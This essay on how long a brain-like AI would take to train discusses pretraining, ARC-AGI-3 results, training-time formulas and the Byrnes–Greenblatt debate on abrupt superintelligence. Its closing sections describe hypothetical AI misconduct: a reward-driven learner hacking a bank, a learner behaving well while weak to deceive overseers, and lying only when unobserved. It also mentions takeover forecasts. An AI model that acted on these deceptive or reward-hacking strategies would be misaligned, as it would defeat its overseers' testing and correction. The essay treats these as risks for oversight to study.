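A recent experiment shows how hard it is to write knowledge directly into a network. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, edited 0.016% of the parameters in a small open model. The edit raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%, mainly by stopping it from repeating itself until it ran out of space. The unedited model already scores 44% to 52% with its long reasoning mode off, which is its normal setting. On another small model that rarely repeated itself, Astra's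 edits raised the score from 6.8% to 7.7% at most, so they transferred very little of Astra's own mathematical knowledge.

Developers could instead leave the borrowed part unchanged and train the learner to use its output. In 2023, Haotian Liu and colleagues connected a trained vision network to a trained language model this way. They first trained a single layer of connections between the two on about 600,000 captioned pictures, then trained that layer and the language model together. The vision network stayed the same throughout, and the combined system could discuss pictures.

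The drawback is that the learner can't see anything the borrowed part misses. In 2024, Shengbang Tong and colleagues found pairs of visibly different photographs that a popular vision network encoded as nearly identical. People scored 96% on simple questions about such pairs, while GPT-4V, one of the best models at the time, scored 39%. Unlike a child who keeps confusing two things, a learner with a fixed vision system can't learn to see the difference.

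Teaching avoids these problems because teacher and pupil only need a shared medium, such as text or pictures. In 2021, Hugo Touvron and colleagues trained image-recognising transformers to match the outputs of a convolutional network, a very different design. The transformers learned more from it than from another transformer. Both designs learn by backpropagation, so this isn't direct evidence about a brain-like learner. But people learn from language models every day without sharing any parameters with them.

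However, a taught learner still has to spend time on lessons, and that time counts towards Y, whereas a successful transplant would remove part of Y. A teacher that always knew what the learner had misunderstood might cover the material in half the usual hours, or in 90% of them. Nobody has measured this for a learner that starts from nothing. Such a learner also couldn't understand explanations in its first months.

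### Robots with a head start

Robotics companies already build trained parts into new learners. In March 2025, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics, which starts from its Gemini model, already trained on text and pictures. The company trained it further on thousands of hours of demonstrations by people operating two-armed robots. After at most 100 more demonstrations of each new task, which took between 15 minutes and an hour to record, it succeeded more than 70% of the time on seven of eight short tasks.

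Longer tasks took more demonstrations. The engineers used 2,000 to 5,000 for each of six such tasks, including folding an origami fox and packing a lunch box, and the robot succeeded 79% of the time on average. A network of the same design that learned from those demonstrations alone never succeeded. The earlier training was therefore essential, but it included both Gemini's original training and the thousands of hours with robots, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

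An experiment by the company Physical Intelligence comes closer to separating them. In April 2025 it announced a household robot system, also built on a vision-language model, that had about 400 hours of practice with mobile robots in about 100 homes, along with data from other robots and the web. The system could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never been in. When the researchers left the web data out of this further training, the system did worse with unfamiliar kinds of objects. One would hope for this benefit from pretraining, since the web has pictures of far more objects than any robot has handled.

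General-purpose models have since become better at controlling robots directly. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41% on the robotics benchmark Ember-0, where the previous best was 20%. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives the same model a score of 79 on a test of how well language models understand, plan and act in the real world. These scores are evidence that broad training helps with physical tasks, but they don't measure how many hours of practice a new skill takes.

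If a brain-like learner could use a head start like the one in Gemini Robotics, r would shrink. A hundred short tasks at an hour each would take about four days, while an infant's walking practice would take 54 days without a break. But the learner would have to be able to use skills from parts that were already trained, and a robot that fails three times in ten still needs more practice.

### What pretraining buys in an unfamiliar game

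Recent evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of permitted actions, and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on the number of actions used, and a model gets 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than a typical first-time human player.

The best verified score by a leading model on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.51% when the test came out in March 2026 and 7.78% in July, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes.

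In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also keeps its hidden reasoning and condenses the history when it gets long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that these two changes tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Zeng and colleagues improved scores by having models write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what had happened, and use the program to plan. With this method, models that predate GPT-6 scored about 99% on the public games, with no change to their parameters. Much of the ability was therefore already there in July, but the models needed a better way to keep track of what they had found out.

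ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's previous version, in the adapted setup, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The human players were about 500 members of the public. In these games, that version met Patel's challenge that a well-trained model should be able to learn new skills from as little experience as an educated person needs.

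But people got through about nine of these games in 90 minutes, so each one tests about ten minutes of learning. Growing up takes years, and each lesson changes how the learner understands the next. The model's parameters also stay the same, so playing one game doesn't make it permanently better at the next. ARC Prize adds that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. The scores are good evidence that enough pretraining makes later learning fast, but they provide very little evidence about whether a brain-like learner could inherit that advantage, or how a model would do after several years of continuous learning.

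It's also hard to say how much of the score pretraining accounts for. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of a contest on the same games scored 72.56% with a system that runs offline, so it can't use the biggest commercial models. Results on the older ARC puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples and applies it, roughly show what is possible without pretraining. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one gaming GPU. It solved 44% of the first set of puzzles but only 7% of the harder second set, ARC-AGI-2. The 2026 contest winner solved 91.25% of ARC-AGI-2, though the two systems differ in much more than pretraining.

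### Wiring in structure by hand

Programmers can also give a learner some knowledge directly, as Monty's designers did with three-dimensional space. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger tried this on ARC-AGI-2 with a program that has no neural network. They gave it ways to recognise basic patterns, and it searches for the shortest set of rules that explains the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time on each.

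The system scored 31.53% when combined with a neural network from the previous year's contest, where the best score had been 24.03%. The two systems didn't need access to each other's internal workings, because each could propose answers. A brain-like learner might use a hand-built calculator or map in the same way.

Hand-wiring works for grid puzzles because a short list of ideas covers most of them. A child's common sense is much harder to write down. In 1984 Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project, whose staff spent decades entering everyday knowledge as logical rules, but the result still fell far short of what a child understands. For a brain-like learner, hand-wiring seems best suited to things a newborn might have, such as a tendency to look at faces. Because missing innate knowledge could add years to training, a few well-chosen lines of code might save more time than a large network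 that is already trained.

### Would hybrids give more warning?

If ready-made parts shorten training, outsiders have less time to notice it. After the first success, saved copies of the trained learner make this worse, because anyone who obtains the file can skip the early years entirely. But the same parts might also make early brain-like systems useful, which would give people advance warning.

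The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt makes this second argument in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects developers to have a weaker version of the brain's algorithm before they have a complete one, and to combine it with language models because the combination would work better. Progress would then continue existing trends more smoothly, though it might speed up. He suggests that a modified brain-like algorithm could do well after imitating the best human data for about 10^26 operations, around five times the computation used to train GPT-4.

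Byrnes answers that brains don't learn by that kind of imitation. A language model trained on examples of people using certain words in a certain context will start producing those words in that context. When Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she says "huh?" instead of repeating it. Byrnes thinks a module that made her repeat it would hinder her learning. He accepts that it helps Alice to predict what Bob would say, but he doesn't count that as imitation. He expects a system that mixes in real imitation to be no better than a language model, and probably worse.

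Greenblatt replies that the label doesn't matter, as long as human data makes progress through the human range more continuous. He adds that language models trained on random code get better in many other contexts, so they do more than repeat their training data.

The history of Go partly supports both Greenblatt and Byrnes. Greenblatt points out that Go programs took years to pass through the human range, and that imitation and human rules of thumb produced quite good players along the way. Byrnes compares brain-like AGI to AlphaZero, which had to learn from scratch. In DeepMind's 2017 experiments with AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, a network that had only imitated human games played better at first, but the self-taught program beat it within 24 hours.

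Byrnes's objection also covers only one kind of hybrid. It doesn't apply when a language model teaches the learner, because the learner could predict and question the model's output without copying it. And it doesn't apply to a product in which the two systems work side by side, as the hand-built puzzle solver and the neural network did. If an immature brain-like learner were good at remembering what happened at work last week, a company might sell it as an addition to a language model long before it could do a whole job.

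Byrnes doubts there would be much to sell. He thinks the cortex is the secret of human intelligence, and that language-model researchers already know about the brain's other useful tricks. Another commenter objects that evolution built the brain in small steps, each of which had to be useful, so a partial copy should be useful too. A third replies that engineers also developed the steam engine in small steps, but if you copy a modern one piece by piece, it may not run until you add the last piece. That is a fair answer to the argument from evolution, but it doesn't show that a copy of the cortex would also need every piece before it worked.

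Greenblatt's case seems stronger for the years just before a working brain-like algorithm, when companies would have good reason to try combining language models with brain-like parts. But a useful hybrid would serve as a warning only if outsiders knew what was in it. Customers might mistake a language model with an early brain-like memory for an ordinary upgrade.

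## How long would training take in all, and would human-level AI then arrive abruptly?

A hybrid could serve as a warning only if it appeared some time before the finished system. How much time people would have depends partly on how quickly a brain-like AI could be trained. Byrnes gave his shortest estimate in *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), where he expects training from random starting values to adult human level to take "maybe a couple weeks". He also expects this kind of AI to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent (much better and faster than people at figuring things out in almost every field) in two years at most. The low end of his range is zero, because the first training run to produce anything that looks like general intelligence could also be the first to produce superintelligence, perhaps in the same week.

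He was more cautious in 2021. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, he estimated that one run of 30 subjective years would take 140 days, and he saw more than about a 25% chance that training would add less than five years in all. He also allowed three to six years for turning researchers' rough code into fast, reliable software. Deep learning took about seven years to get from AlexNet, the image classifier that made it famous in 2012, to GPT-2 in 2019, and he assumed that a new kind of AI could reuse much of what the industry had built by then.

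By 2024 Byrnes was guessing that training would take months. His 2025 essay still includes the work of speeding up the code, but he now expects researchers to do most of it early, while the systems are still toys and few people are watching. So even if the total work is the same as in his 2021 estimate, outsiders would get less warning.

Fitting twenty years, or about 7,300 days, into two weeks takes a total speed-up of about 520-fold. In a footnote, Byrnes says he is assuming a "100+-fold" speed-up over people, with every kind of gain included. At exactly 100-fold, training would take 73 days. The "100+" allows for a larger speed-up, but the two-week figure requires one about five times as large.

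Most of that factor of five could come from needing less experience. Leaving out sleep cuts 20 years to about 12, and if an efficient upbringing takes only 4 waking years, the bottom of the range for Y, fitting it into two weeks requires a gain of about 104. Running at 50 times human speed and gaining a factor of 2 from copies would be roughly enough. Two weeks is therefore possible with middling assumptions about hardware, but only with the most favourable guess about experience. This schedule also leaves no time for live conversation or physical practice. If those took one of the two weeks, the learner would need a gain of about 210 on everything else.

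### Three worked cases

The formula for total training time is T = n × [Y / (p × s) + r]. These three cases show how much the answer depends on what goes in:

| Case | Subjective years (Y) | Gain from copies (p) | Speed-up (s) | Real-time years per run (r) | Runs in a row (n) | Total time (T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gains | 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 20 years |
| Moderate gains | 15 | 2 | 10 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 years |
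| Large gains | 15 | 5 | 100 | 0 | 1 | 11 days |

In the first case, speed matters most. Running the learner and its world at ten times human speed would cut 20 years to two.

In the moderate case, each run takes nine months of sped-up learning and six months of real-time experience, and the developers need two runs. A tenfold faster computer would cut the total from 30 months to about 14, and even an infinitely fast one would leave a year of real-time experience. Avoiding the big mistake that makes the second run necessary would cut the total to 15 months, saving almost as much time as the tenfold faster computer.

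The 11-day case depends heavily on r being zero. If the learner needed half a year of real-time experience, the total would rise to more than six months, about 18 times as long. A second full run would add only another 11 days.

If a machine learned as much from an hour as a person does, one training run would take about eight days with every term at the most favourable end of its range, and about 18 months with every term at the least favourable end. Middling values, such as 8 subjective years, a 30-fold speed-up, a threefold gain from copies and a month of real-time experience, give about two months. Training could take much longer if the machine lacked important innate knowledge or learned as inefficiently as today's networks.

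### How many runs, and how long would developers wait?

Byrnes's guess of one or two full runs assumes that smaller trials will find most of the problems first. But a smaller trial of a brain-like AI has to use either a smaller network or less training. A smaller network may fail just because it is small, and a shorter training run can't reveal a fault that only appears after 14 years of experience. Developers may have to complete at least one full run before they know what can go wrong late in training.

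Cheap computing would let the developers test many settings at once. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimated in 2025 that 3 × 10^23 operations cost about $200,000 and would cost about $30,000 five years later. At the 2025 price, the 10^24 operations in Cotra's estimate of a human upbringing would cost about $700,000. A company could run a hundred upbringings at once for about $70 million, each with different settings, and keep the best learner. Those runs would count as one in the formula because they happen at the same time. The developers would need a second round only if they had to learn something from the first.

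Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) point out in *The longest training run* that hardware also fails during long runs. When Meta trained its language model OPT on a cluster of 128 machines, it couldn't train for more than a day or two without a failure that needed manual repair. Much less progress is lost if copies of the model are saved along the way, but somebody still has to find and fix each failure.

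Byrnes thinks developers would speed up the code before starting a run that takes years. Suppose three months of work makes the code four times as fast. A year-long run then takes three months, and the project finishes in six months instead of twelve. If the run has to be repeated, the total is nine months instead of two years.

Sevilla and colleagues turn this into a more general argument about when to start. Suppose the computing power that a dollar buys grows at a steady rate g, and a developer has to finish at time T. A run that starts at time S gets an amount of computation proportional to

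e^(g × S) × (T − S)

If a training run must end by a fixed date, starting it later allows better computers but leaves less time to use them. The run does the most computation if it lasts 1/g years, where g is the yearly rate of improvement. That is 3.6 years if only hardware improves, at an estimated rate of 0.281 a year. If algorithms improve too, the two rates add together and the best length is shorter.

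In a later update of these figures, Epoch AI estimates that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of 1.35 a year and that algorithms improve threefold a year. The combined rate is ln(1.35) + ln(3), or about 1.4 a year, which gives a best training length of 8.6 months, with a plausible range of 6 to 14. Training runs for leading language models have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and on that trend they will reach that length around 2027. So a run of several months would be normal for a big company, but a run of several years would be unusual.

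The calculation is about total computation, but the same reasoning applies if the limit is how fast one copy of the learner can run, as it may be for a brain-like AI. Suppose a learner needs 20 subjective years and today's computers can run it only at human speed, but that speed improves by 35% a year. If the developers start at once and never change the hardware, they will finish in 20 years. If they wait six years, the computer will be six times as fast, so the run will take 3.3 years and they will finish after 9.3. If they start at once and move the partly trained learner to a faster computer whenever one comes out, they will finish in 6.5 years.

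That rate of improvement may be too optimistic for a single copy, since memory has been improving more slowly than processors. But the example suggests that nobody would wait 20 years for a run to finish just because the first computers were slow. Faster chips would not shorten real-time experience, such as a conversation with a person or a year-long quarrel. If training a brain-like AI does take years, the most likely reasons are that the AI needs a lot of real-time experience or that several runs have failed.

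The length of a training run would also matter after the first success. If every new design had to be trained from scratch, two-week runs would allow 26 generations a year and year-long runs would allow only one. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tentatively concludes that, for AI systems that do their own research, retraining would make progress accelerate more slowly but wouldn't stop the acceleration. The estimated delay depends on how long runs are to begin with. It is smaller in the note's theoretical analysis, where runs have already become very short, than in its spreadsheet model, which starts with longer ones. A brain-like learner's runs couldn't keep getting shorter if each one included months of real-time experience.

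### Why a short run isn't enough

Large language models went from not existing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023. No single training run took anywhere near five years. Most of the time went on building bigger computers, improving the designs and finding out what the previous model couldn't do. Outsiders could watch the progress from one model to the next.

The same could happen with brain-like AI. Suppose the first design stops improving at the level of a three-year-old, the next at the level of a five-year-old, and so on, with six months of research between them. Ten such designs would take five years, even if each needed only two weeks of training. Human-level AI would arrive abruptly only if training were short and one of the early designs reached an adult level without stalling.

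Byrnes expects human-level AI to arrive abruptly. He guesses that once a brain-like system does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of research in two years. He notes that in *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, language models cross the same gap after millions of person-years.

Byrnes's main reason is that he thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core, which brains have and language models lack. Language models get most of their ability by imitating human text, so they became useful long before they could figure everything out for themselves. A brain-like learner can't get its ability that way. Byrnes argues that any gap in its design that could keep it from becoming superintelligent would also keep it from using language well or doing useful intellectual work, so by the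 time it could do those things, its developers would have solved nearly all the hard problems.

He thinks developers could then easily improve it by adding neurons, running it faster, making it more curious about ideas and less about gossip, or copying it. If they got stuck on a detail, they could look for the answer in roughly 100,000 neuroscience papers.

Byrnes doesn't think this would require recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. He made the point again in early 2026 on the podcast Doom Debates, saying that if human-level AI is possible, so is a version that runs a hundred times faster, and so are a million copies that communicate directly with one another. A single learner at that speed would do a century of thinking in a year, with no change to its design.

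He had assumed that people would do most of the research, and in 2025 he expected language models to remain helpful tools, like a programming library. Language models can now complete software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, so a purely human research effort looks less likely. AI systems could do 30 person-years of computer work very quickly, though working out how the cortex learns may also require experiments on brains.

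### Would weaker versions come first?

Greenblatt thinks people would see weaker and more expensive versions of brain-like AI before the efficient one. In his comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, he says he expects someone to use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. He also doubts that a simple core means quick progress. He says the core of a modern language model would fit in a 30-page guide, but researchers still needed many years to get this far.

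Some of his evidence comes from AlphaGo Zero, the self-taught Go program. Between about the 15th and 40th hours of one training run, it went from roughly the level of the 1,000th-best human player to somewhat better than the best. The change would have looked instantaneous to anyone checking once a week.

Greenblatt measures the same progress in computation. By the 40th hour, the run had used 2.7 times as much computation as by the 15th, and he estimates the improvement over that period at about 1.9 standard deviations of human skill (a standard deviation measures how much people differ; only about 2% of people are more than two above average). At that rate, ten times as much computation would raise skill by about four standard deviations. He lowers this to between two and four, partly because progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast.

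A skilled player is about two standard deviations above the median, and Greenblatt puts strongly superhuman play at 7.5. He estimates that a system would need about 30 to 300 times as much computation to cover the 5.5 standard deviations in between. He expects general AI systems to improve more slowly once they match the best people, gaining about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in computation. At that rate, going three standard deviations beyond the best human would take about 300 times as much computation.

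How much calendar time that would take depends on the learner. Suppose a system trains for two weeks on ten H100s and matches the best people. If it could make good use of 300 times as many GPUs, its developers would need 3,000, which a large company could find quickly. If it could only use the extra computation by training for longer on the same machines at the same speed, a further 300-fold increase would take more than 11 years. The Go figures therefore support a gradual climb only if the first impressive systems already use most of the available hardware, or if they can't use more of it in parallel.

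Greenblatt suggests that the first systems might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human lifetime to match top experts, though they would already be better than people at some tasks. By Cotra's estimate of the computation in a lifetime, that is 10^27 operations, about 50 times as many as GPT-4's training used. At the commenter's 2025 price, it would cost about $700 million. Few companies could afford that, and nobody would do a hundred such training runs in parallel.

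It could then take years to remove the inefficiency. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes cites three estimates which imply that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level halves every six to eight months. A thousandfold improvement takes about ten halvings, or five to seven years at those rates. Byrnes thinks these estimates are somewhat misleading even for language models. In a note he added to *Foom & Doom 1* in July 2026, he says that the measured improvements come largely from language models' heavy use of data and computation, and that brain-like AI wouldn't have the same long series of inefficiencies to remove.

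More generally, he argues that progress would be gradual only if some bottleneck kept the new systems below superintelligence, even after hundreds of person-years of experiments, while still letting them do impressive things. If one ingredient is easy to improve, the bottleneck must be something else, and he can't see what that would be.

That is a fair challenge, but it's a weak basis for a forecast about an algorithm nobody has found. Greenblatt's inefficient first version is one possible bottleneck, and faults that appear only late in a full upbringing are another. A third commenter suggests that the brain might depend on about 20 separate innovations. A machine with only some of them might be as capable as an unskilled worker, or as capable as an expert but extremely expensive to run, while researchers spent years finding the rest.

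Slow collection of real-world data might also stop AI progress from accelerating. Forethought looked into such bottlenecks, including having to record millions of examples of every job, and wasn't convinced that they would. This somewhat supports Byrnes, though the investigation started from today's algorithms, which need a lot of data.

In reply to the idea of 20 innovations, Byrnes says that a system missing some of them wouldn't yet be doing anything impressive that language models couldn't do. That may be true, but his claim then depends heavily on what counts as impressive. A brain-like system has to beat language models to get much attention, and language models are far better now than when he wrote the essay. As they improve, a brain-like system would be further along in its development before people noticed it, so they would have less warning even if it developed no faster.

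The arrival of brain-like AI might also change the world less. Byrnes compares language models to older Go programs and brain-like AI to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt points out that, on this analogy, language models would already be doing a large share of human work when brain-like AI overtook them. People would be used to powerful AI, even if they hadn't prepared for this kind.

Gradual progress could still be fast enough to leave people with very little time. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, is the best-known defender of the gradual view. In Byrnes's summary, Christiano expects world output to double over a full four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. But according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. That forecast is about the systems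 companies are building today, so it isn't evidence that Byrnes is right about brain-like AI.

Byrnes hasn't lengthened his own estimate. On Doom Debates, he said he expected the new kind of AI to go from almost unknown to radically superintelligent in a year or two, or less. He admitted that how much language models can now do would probably have surprised him, and he has stopped saying that they will plateau. He still thinks they will never match people at building up new fields of knowledge over long periods, and expects a different kind of AI to do it.

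### A long childhood that nobody notices

Suppose outsiders would take a brain-like learner seriously only in the last fifth of its training, when it could do things that language models couldn't. They would have four years of warning in a 20-year run, three months in a 15-month run, and about two days in an 11-day run. Slower training gives more warning, but most of the training would be over before the warning started.

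A machine with the abilities of a five-year-old might amaze a developmental psychologist, but it would be much less exciting to a company that already had an AI program writing its software. Byrnes thinks people would probably see such research much as they see probabilistic programming today, a branch of computer science that has a few enthusiasts and some commercial uses but that most people ignore. He expects the algorithms to stay about that obscure until shortly before superintelligence.

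On Doom Debates, he used aircraft and rockets to explain why early progress might not look useful. A new heat-resistant tile for spacecraft doesn't improve airliners, so an airline would have no reason to care about it. Similarly, researchers could find an essential part of the brain's algorithm that did nothing for language models. Greenblatt, by contrast, expected companies to combine the two.

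Byrnes also doubts that developers would release an immature system. If training is cheap, they won't need early customers to pay for it. An engineer could spend a month making a much better version instead of turning the current one into a product. The developers might also want time to study the system, or have safety or ethical worries about using it. But he allows that an early version might make money in robotics.

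This argument is convincing for a small team with cheap training runs, but less so for a project that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Investors would want to see results, suppliers would know about the computers, and some of the staff would probably talk. Greenblatt's expensive first version would therefore be harder to hide than the small project Byrnes imagines, but to outsiders it could still look like another large language-model project.

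The research might not even be secret. Byrnes thinks brain-like AI will come mainly from researchers who test small models and publish their papers and code. Anyone can read these, but very few people could tell which of hundreds of unimpressive results mattered. He expects that once the method is well known, tens of thousands of groups will be able to train such a system from scratch. Even a government that knew what every giant data centre was running would then miss most of these groups.

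### What could overseers test during a childhood?

If overseers knew about the learner, they could learn a lot from watching it grow up. For example, they could compare its progress in the first two subjective years with a forecast for the third, and find out whether they could predict when it would reach adult level. They could also raise two identical learners with different rewards and see how their behaviour diverged.

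Rewards would deserve particular attention. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes describes an AI with a built-in drive to increase the balance of a bank account. He thinks this would work well for a while, because a weak system could only make money in the ways its developers had in mind. A more capable one might borrow the money or hack into the bank's website. In a slow childhood, overseers could set up a simulated bank and watch for the learner's first attempt at something like that. They could then return to an earlier saved copy and try a different reward.

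Overseers could also give a saved copy the same test a thousand times in slightly different circumstances, and unlike a child, it wouldn't remember the earlier attempts. They could see whether it lied only when lying would benefit it, or only when it thought nobody was checking.

But a learner that never stops learning can change after a test. Byrnes points out that it might fail to understand something during a test and work it out later. A capable learner might also have good reason to behave well while it is weak. He calls this the King Lear problem, after the king whose daughters flatter him until he gives them his kingdom. Good behaviour at a subjective age of eight would be some evidence about the adult, but much weaker evidence than the same behaviour in a human child, because we know a child's drives from long experience of other people.

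Speed makes all this harder. If 15 subjective years take two weeks, the learner ages by more than a year every day, and by nearly three years over a weekend while staff are away.

However, the overseers wouldn't have to keep up, because the developers could pause the machine's upbringing. If they paused it for a week of tests after every subjective year, they would add about 15 weeks, extending the two-week upbringing to four months. The time available for testing therefore depends more on whether the developers are willing to wait than on how fast the learner can grow up.

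Byrnes doubts that developers would wait long. He thinks a deliberate slowdown would need one group to be far ahead of everyone else, keep its algorithm secret and use its lead for careful testing. Even then, he expects the slowdown to gain months at best. Secrecy would also prevent independent researchers from checking the group's tests or doing much safety research on the system. If the group published the algorithm instead, more people could work on making it safe, but rivals could start training their own systems.
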